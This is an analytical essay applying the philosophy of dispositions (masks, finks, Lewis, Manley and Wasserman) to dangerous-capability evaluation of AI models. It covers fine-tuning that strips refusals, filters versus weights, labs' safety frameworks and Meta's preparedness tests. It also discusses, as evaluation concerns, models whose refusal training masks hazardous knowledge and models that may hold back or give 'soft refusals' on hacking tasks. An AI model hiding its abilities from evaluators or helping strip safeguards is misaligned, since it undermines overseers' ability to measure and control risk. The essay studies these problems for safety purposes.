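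They also trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology, expecting this to make the models even less knowledgeable. Instead, scores on dangerous biology often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models more sensitive to biological language, and so better at guessing. A score can therefore rise after fine-tuning even when the model hasn't recovered a hidden fact or learned a true one.

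### Would enough training make any model capable?

With enough training, a network that starts with random weights can learn to write about chemistry. If success after retraining showed that a model had the capability all along, every sufficiently large network would have every capability that training can produce.

Philosophers have met this problem before. Turyn describes a proposal by Stephen Mumford for dealing with masks. Mumford suggests saying that a fragile thing would break under ideal conditions, instead of listing everything that might protect it. Manley and Wasserman reply that a sheet of paper would also break if someone dropped it under ideal conditions for breaking, perhaps after freezing it until it was brittle. It would follow that paper is fragile, which it isn't.

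One answer is to say that a model has a capability if retraining brings it out with less than some fixed amount of effort. This excludes the random network, but any particular limit is arbitrary, and the effort required depends on more than what the model already has. A model that lacks a single fact may learn it from a handful of examples, and it would then count as having had the capability before it knew the fact. A model can also have all the facts and be hard to retrain because a developer has made it resistant. Deeb and Roger tested one such defence and recovered the hidden answers, but only after a wider search for suitable training settings than the other methods needed. A model that self-destructs under retraining could fail the test even though it had the knowledge when the test began.

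It is also unclear which costs to count. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons might be much harder to assemble. A limit set in GPU hours would leave out the cost of data. An attacker who already had the data would also spend less than one who did not, so whether the same weights had the capability would depend on the attacker.

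Another answer is that a model can have a capability to a greater or lesser degree. Voudouris and colleagues hold that dispositions are graded and comparable, as when we say one glass is more fragile than another. Paper might then be fragile to a tiny degree. Similarly, the less retraining a model needs, the more of the capability it would have. Harding and Sharadin more modestly suggest using the resources fine-tuning takes to measure how hard the capability is to elicit.

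Grading models by how much retraining they need to show a capability removes the need for an arbitrary cut-off, but it does not separate a hidden capability from an easily learned one. A model that knows the chemistry and stubbornly refuses might need as much retraining as a willing model that lacks the knowledge but learns quickly, and the two would get the same grade. The grade is a useful measure of how close a model is to showing a capability, but it does not establish whether the model already has what it needs.

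It is better to compare the model with a control, a similar model that never learned the material, especially at several points as both go through the same retraining. This table shows invented scores on a test where guessing gives 25%.

| Documents used in retraining | Model under test | Model never taught | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| 100 | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
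| 10,000 | 78% | 45% | 33 points |
| 1,000,000 | 85% | 83% | 2 points |

Without retraining, both models fail, one because it refuses and the other because it lacks the knowledge, but after a million documents both succeed. In between, the first model does better, which is good evidence that it already had something the second lacked. This answers the objection about paper, because the same limited training can reveal a difference between the models even though enough training would make both succeed, just as the same test can reveal that glass is fragile and paper is not even though suitable conditions would break both.

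The control is hard to get. The computing contract for all of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs came to $476,000, and their models are small. Training a second copy of a leading commercial model without some of the biology would cost far more. Deeb and Roger's method is much cheaper because the facts left out of the retraining serve as a check within a single model, but it applies only to separate facts. Evaluators will often have neither kind of control for a complex skill in a large model.

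### Estimating a capability from harmless tasks

Evaluators can also leave the safeguard in place and extrapolate from harmless tasks, as Voudouris and colleagues propose. Because the model is unaltered, the test can't have supplied the ability. For a cyberattack, they might vary the number of steps, how unusual the security flaw is, and how much specialist knowledge the task takes.

Suppose a model completes 81% of harmless four-step syntheses and 66% of eight-step ones. Both figures fit a success rate of about 95% per step. If that rate holds for longer routes, the model should complete about 54% of twelve-step syntheses, and the evaluator might expect the same of a hazardous route of that length. But if the hazardous route also depends on an obscure fact that the model has only a 10% chance of knowing, the estimate falls to about 5%.

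Evaluators already rely on a rough form of this inference. Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests, and the released model often refused questions on only one of them, because the other three ask mostly about ordinary laboratory work. They could use those three to estimate the model's abilities without changing its refusals. Zhu and colleagues likewise used science questions as a stand-in for harmful biology. Both groups assumed that a model that does well on such questions will also do well on the dangerous task. They did not identify what makes that task hard and extrapolate to it.

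Two results show when a model's general ability is a good guide to its ability in biology. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, but had not done so for an earlier model, o4-mini. The two models had similar scores on general tests, and their biology scores were also similar once Wallace and colleagues had trained o4-mini not to refuse. General ability was a poor guide for O'Brien and colleagues' models. The models trained on filtered data matched those trained on unfiltered data on general tests, but did clearly worse on dangerous biology.

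The amount of data removed probably explains the difference. If a fact appears in five documents and a developer drops half of all documents at random, the chance of losing all five is about 3%. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a test. If it catches each of the five independently at that rate, the chance of losing them all is about 90%. Anyone who wants to infer a dangerous capability from general ability therefore needs to know how thoroughly the developer filtered the data, and companies seldom publish this in detail.

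An evaluator who doesn't know can choose harmless tasks closer to the hazardous material. The questions on which the filtered models did badly were harmless, but they drew on the same specialised literature as that material. A poor score on such questions would be a reason not to extrapolate from the model's performance in general chemistry or biology. But the closer the questions come to the hazard, the more likely a refusal-trained model is to refuse them too. If it does, the mask hides the evidence she was trying to collect without removing the mask.

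## Which attribution suits which purpose

Philosophers who distrust talk of masks would instead say that a chatbot is disposed to supply a synthesis route when asked with its output filter off, and not disposed to supply one when asked with the filter on. The chatbot's behaviour fits both statements, so no disposition has failed to show itself and there is no need for a mask to explain it. Manley and Wasserman call this strategy "getting specific". If it works, evaluators can stop asking whether a model that refuses still has the capability, and report what it does under each set of safeguards.

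### Getting specific

Lewis favoured this approach for poisons. In *Finkish Dispositions* he suggested that he and the defenders of masks might differ only in "styles of book-keeping", and he gave a reason to prefer his own. Someone who says that an antidote masks a poison's disposition to kill will presumably also say that the poison is disposed to kill when swallowed without its antidote. Once she says that, she gains little by adding that the poison has a masked disposition to kill.

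Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen go further and deny that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They say it is disposed to break when struck without the packing, which is a different disposition. Each claim then agrees with its conditional, so the simple conditional analysis survives. By the same reasoning, a dead wire attached to Martin's electro-fink is live, and a styrofoam dish within earshot of the Hater is disposed to break when struck. The Encyclopedia counts this uniformity in their favour, since Lewis needs a separate device for each kind of case. The drawback is that a thing's surroundings can change its dispositions. This seems minor for a deployed system, because nobody expects its behaviour to depend on the weights alone.

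Manley and Wasserman object that some troublesome cases contain no interference to exclude. Their example is a tough concrete block with one weak spot, which they call its Achilles' heel. If the next blow is the one that would break it, adding "in the absence of finks and masks" changes nothing, and the analysis still implies that the block is disposed to break. A defender can specify that the block is disposed to break under that blow and no other. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether to call the block tough, because that requires weighing this blow against all the others. Similarly, an evaluator can truthfully report that a model reveals a synthesis route in response to one bizarre string of characters, but a regulator would still have to ask how likely anyone is to find that string.

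They also point out that dispositions come in degrees, whereas a conditional is either true or false. The obvious reply is to include a probability in the response, so that one system, for example, is disposed to supply the route on 6% of requests and another on 0.5%.

The same reply helps against Turyn, who thinks getting specific is too unnatural to be worth adopting unless it handles every case, and that chance prevents it from handling every case. If the disposition is to answer 6% of the time, a single failure needs no further explanation.

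Choi takes a similar view of the boy who dropped the football, treating his ability to score as a disposition that works only some of the time. Turyn agrees about the football but thinks drunkenness is different, because it interferes with abilities that the drinker has. A single percentage does not show this difference. A system might succeed 6% of the time because its model is poor at chemistry, or because a filter stops nine out of ten of a good model's answers. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator also has to report the model's success rate without the filter. If she always reports both figures, Lewis seems right that any question left over is a matter of book-keeping.

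Refusal training is harder to handle this way. A filter can be removed without changing the weights, but refusal training can't, because it shaped them. A specifier therefore has to include the removal in the stimulus and say that the model is disposed to supply the route when someone suppresses its refusals and then asks. By the same method, a model that never learned chemistry is disposed to supply the route when someone teaches it chemistry and then asks. The two claims have the same form, so to separate them we need to know how much of the answer the added step supplies, which is the old question about the causal basis.

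### The packer and the vandal

Two people can disagree about a disposition and both be right. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* retells Justin Fisher's example of a factory worker who wraps objects in protective foam. He correctly thinks each one is disposed to break when struck. A vandal then tries to smash them while they are still wrapped. The vases survive, but the other objects break because the worker packed them badly. The vandal concludes that the vases are not disposed to break when struck, and she is also right, because she means struck while wrapped in foam.

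A company that serves a model online needs the vandal's judgement about its customers. They can reach the model only through the filters, so the company has to know which requests get through. Somebody who holds the weights can use the model without the filters, as the packer can handle the vases without their packing, although a thief who has stolen the weights does not share the packer's wish to protect. The company's own weights could be stolen, so it also needs the packer's judgement when it decides how well to guard its computers.

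The vandal's judgement also depends on her being in a hurry, because she could unwrap the vases if she had a few more minutes. A user of an online service can spend months looking for weaknesses in the filter but can't remove it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers generally make the two judgements separately. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its rules for dangerous capabilities. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, largely by itself. OpenAI treated the rating as a reason to require stronger safeguards and did not lower it once they were in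 place, which makes sense only if the rating is about the model itself.

The 2025 version of the framework made the separation explicit by calling for tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons, and for a separate report on the safeguards. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework because Astra was close to the Critical threshold. Blocking a capability left in the weights requires ongoing computation, and OpenAI's new monitoring came with a computing overhead of about 20%.

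The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company should test models without safety mechanisms, such as harmlessness training, that could hide what they can do, because attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of 2025, also set capability thresholds, and it divided protections into security measures, which protect the weights from theft, and deployment measures, which limit misuse of the product. The packer's judgement determines how much security a model needs, and the vandal's judgement determines whether the deployment measures are good enough.

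The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, developers of the most advanced models should bring out a model's capabilities with methods at least as good as those available to realistic misusers, including fine-tuning where appropriate. Separately, they should test whether their safeguards work and whether people could get around them. The chapter also provides for outside evaluators to have access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. The comparison with realistic misusers makes the result depend on who is likely to attack the model and with what resources.

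A helpful-only model has different weights from the released model, so its score is indirect evidence about the released model. The score will overstate what an attacker could get from the released model if refusal training has weakened that model's reasoning, and it may understate this if the developer spent less effort on training the helpful-only version.

### Refusals in Meta's tests

Some developers test the model they are going to release and count the refusals. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a 32-billion-weight programming model that Meta published for anyone to download. Meta compared it with three existing open models and concluded that it added no serious risk beyond theirs.

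On 13 tests that did not involve tools, Code World Model refused only 0.12% of the questions on one test and none on the others. Most of the refusals came from one of the comparison models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It refused 3.75% of one set of questions about laboratory work with dangerous organisms and 3.29% of another. (Meta's text also mentions refusals on a third set, about laboratory protocols, but its table gives 0% for that set.)

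These refusals could hardly have changed the conclusion. On the first set, gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% and Code World Model 69.5%. If Meta marked refusals as wrong, and gpt-oss-120b would have done as well on those questions as on the rest, its score without refusals would have been about 79.5%. That correction would widen the older model's lead, which supports Meta's claim that the new one adds little. Refusals by Code World Model would have been more worrying, because they would have made the model Meta was about to publish look weaker than it was.

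In Meta's tests on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice about how to solve a puzzle without taking the steps itself. Meta calls these possible "soft refusals" and thinks they may help to explain why the model solved none of the eight hard puzzles, while the other three models each solved one. But gpt-oss-120b solved 11 puzzles overall, more than any of the others, so a difference of one hard puzzle is weak evidence of masking. The count of refusals on the other tests would not include behaviour like this.

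Two features of the hacking tests reduce the effect of soft refusals. Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success. A model that holds back on 90% of its attempts and succeeds on the rest has about a 65% chance of solving the puzzle at least once, but if it holds back on 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. In another test, on ten practice machines, a model that failed at a step received the correct result and went on to the next, so holding back once lost it one step instead of the whole task. None of the four models fully broke into any machine, though on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the steps.

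Meta also tried six system prompts on some of the biology tests. Having no system prompt generally worked best, and on one virology test the scores ranged from 20.2% to 24.0%. Meta did not fine-tune Code World Model to be harmful, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak when the weights are published, because one expert could retrain the model and post the result for people without that expertise to use. Code World Model refused so little that training away its refusals would probably not have raised its scores much. Training that taught it more about hacking or biology might have, and Meta says it plans to explore fine-tuning in future.

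### Publishing, serving and vetting

An invented example shows why it matters to match the attribution to the decision. Suppose 100 people would use a model to get help with a weapon if they could. One of them gets into a programme that gives vetted users the model without filters. Each person tries once, and an attempt succeeds 60% of the time without filters and 0.5% with them.

| Decision | People trying | Chance of success | Expected successes |
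|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the filtered model to the public | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Give vetted users the model without filters | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Publish the weights | 100 | 60% | 60 |

A company deciding whether to publish weights needs to know what people could do with them, including after some retraining. If it relied on its tests of the filtered service, it would expect 0.5 successes instead of 60. It couldn't correct the mistake, because it can't take back downloaded copies. Refusal rates would mislead it in the same way, since fine-tuning can remove refusals. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that controlling the training data is the most robust protection for open models. This agrees with the finding that models trained on filtered data resisted retraining far longer than models with safeguards added afterwards.

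A company that serves a model online can make the opposite mistake, judging the service only by what the weights can do. It would then have to withhold any model with a dangerous capability, however good the filters were. The 0.5% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to serve the model. The company also needs the 60%, because its own staff may use the model without the public filters, and because filters can fail, as Anthropic's did when a setting switched them off for contractors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly describes different protections for different stages. OpenAI contains models in isolated computing environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse when it serves them to outsiders.

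Anthropic's decision that month to pause general release of new frontier models is another example. Amodei announced that the pause would last until the company's misuse filters had improved. Better filters would leave the weights as capable as before, so the condition for ending the pause concerns the deployed system. The pause also doesn't protect the weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company announced at the same time that it was delaying training of its next model. That delay postponed the date when a new set of capable weights would exist for anyone to misuse or steal.

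Vetted access needs an attribution between these two. Anthropic gives selected partners a model without some of the classifiers that protect the public version, but that model has still had refusal training. Testing the public version would understate what the partners can get, and testing a helpful-only model might overstate it. If refusal training cut the success rate in the example from 60% to 20%, the expected number of successes among vetted users would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, below the figure for the public service. A company that tested just the helpful-only version might wrongly deny access to people who defend computer networks. So the evaluator has to test the exact version vetted users will get.

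Vetting changes who can make a request, but it doesn't mask the system's disposition to answer, which stays just as strong. Someone who steals a vetted user's account gets the same answers the user would have got. People who pass vetting also tend to be experts, and Anthropic found in its chemical-weapons tests that experts got better help from the model than other users did. The evaluator should therefore test the vetted version with experts, even if she tests the public version with novices.

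### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, by which they mean getting a model to follow human intentions and values. What alignment requires depends on context. An answer that is right in a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context. For example, they say a system should never give anyone detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal. They also think developers who treat these limits as a by-product of alignment will concentrate on training the model and neglect the choice of training data and the software around the model.

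They answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no further limits. They reply that alignment will always depend on context, so the model needs another safeguard for when an attacker manipulates the context. The second is that dangerous knowledge is too entangled with useful knowledge to remove cleanly. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but think it is still worth making the knowledge harder to extract, since most attackers have limited resources.

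The distinction between a masked capability and a missing one supports the claim that alignment and capability removal are separate goals. Alignment training affects whether a model tries to help, and a model that never tries may still have everything it needs to do so. A developer could therefore do very well at alignment without removing any capability from the weights. The two goals need separate tests, even if one round of training serves both.

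Their definition of capability control is less satisfactory because it doesn't specify who is trying to elicit a capability or what access they have. It covers "inhibition or erasure" of the capability, provided that nobody can elicit it. A perfect filter would meet this condition for users of an online service but not for a thief who has the weights. Specifying the person and their access would split capability control into two goals, limiting what a deployed system gives people and limiting what its weights contain.

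Those two goals can conflict. A company can lift a filter for a vetted vaccine laboratory, but the laboratory can't get knowledge from the model that the company has removed from its weights. Siddiqui and colleagues would accept that for guidance on making pathogens more lethal, since they want that limit to hold for everyone. A limit on everyone would be a poor rule for hacking, where defenders need many of the same skills as attackers and both OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted users more access.

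Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that capability control causes most of the "alignment tax", the loss of performance that comes with alignment training. As evidence they point to models that refuse harmless requests. But these models may still be able to answer the requests, so the refusals are not evidence that training has damaged any ability. Better evidence comes from the studies in which training on refusals lowered accuracy on reasoning problems.

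Removing facts may not remove the capability either. A large model might work out a dangerous procedure by combining harmless facts that the developer left in, a problem that Siddiqui and colleagues call compositional generalization. If it could do this reliably, it would have the capability even though nobody had taught it the procedure. Siddiqui and colleagues think safeguards around the model are the best protection in this case. The hard limit on a model that can reason its way back to what its developer removed would therefore have to be a mask, which would protect only a system whose weights stay private.
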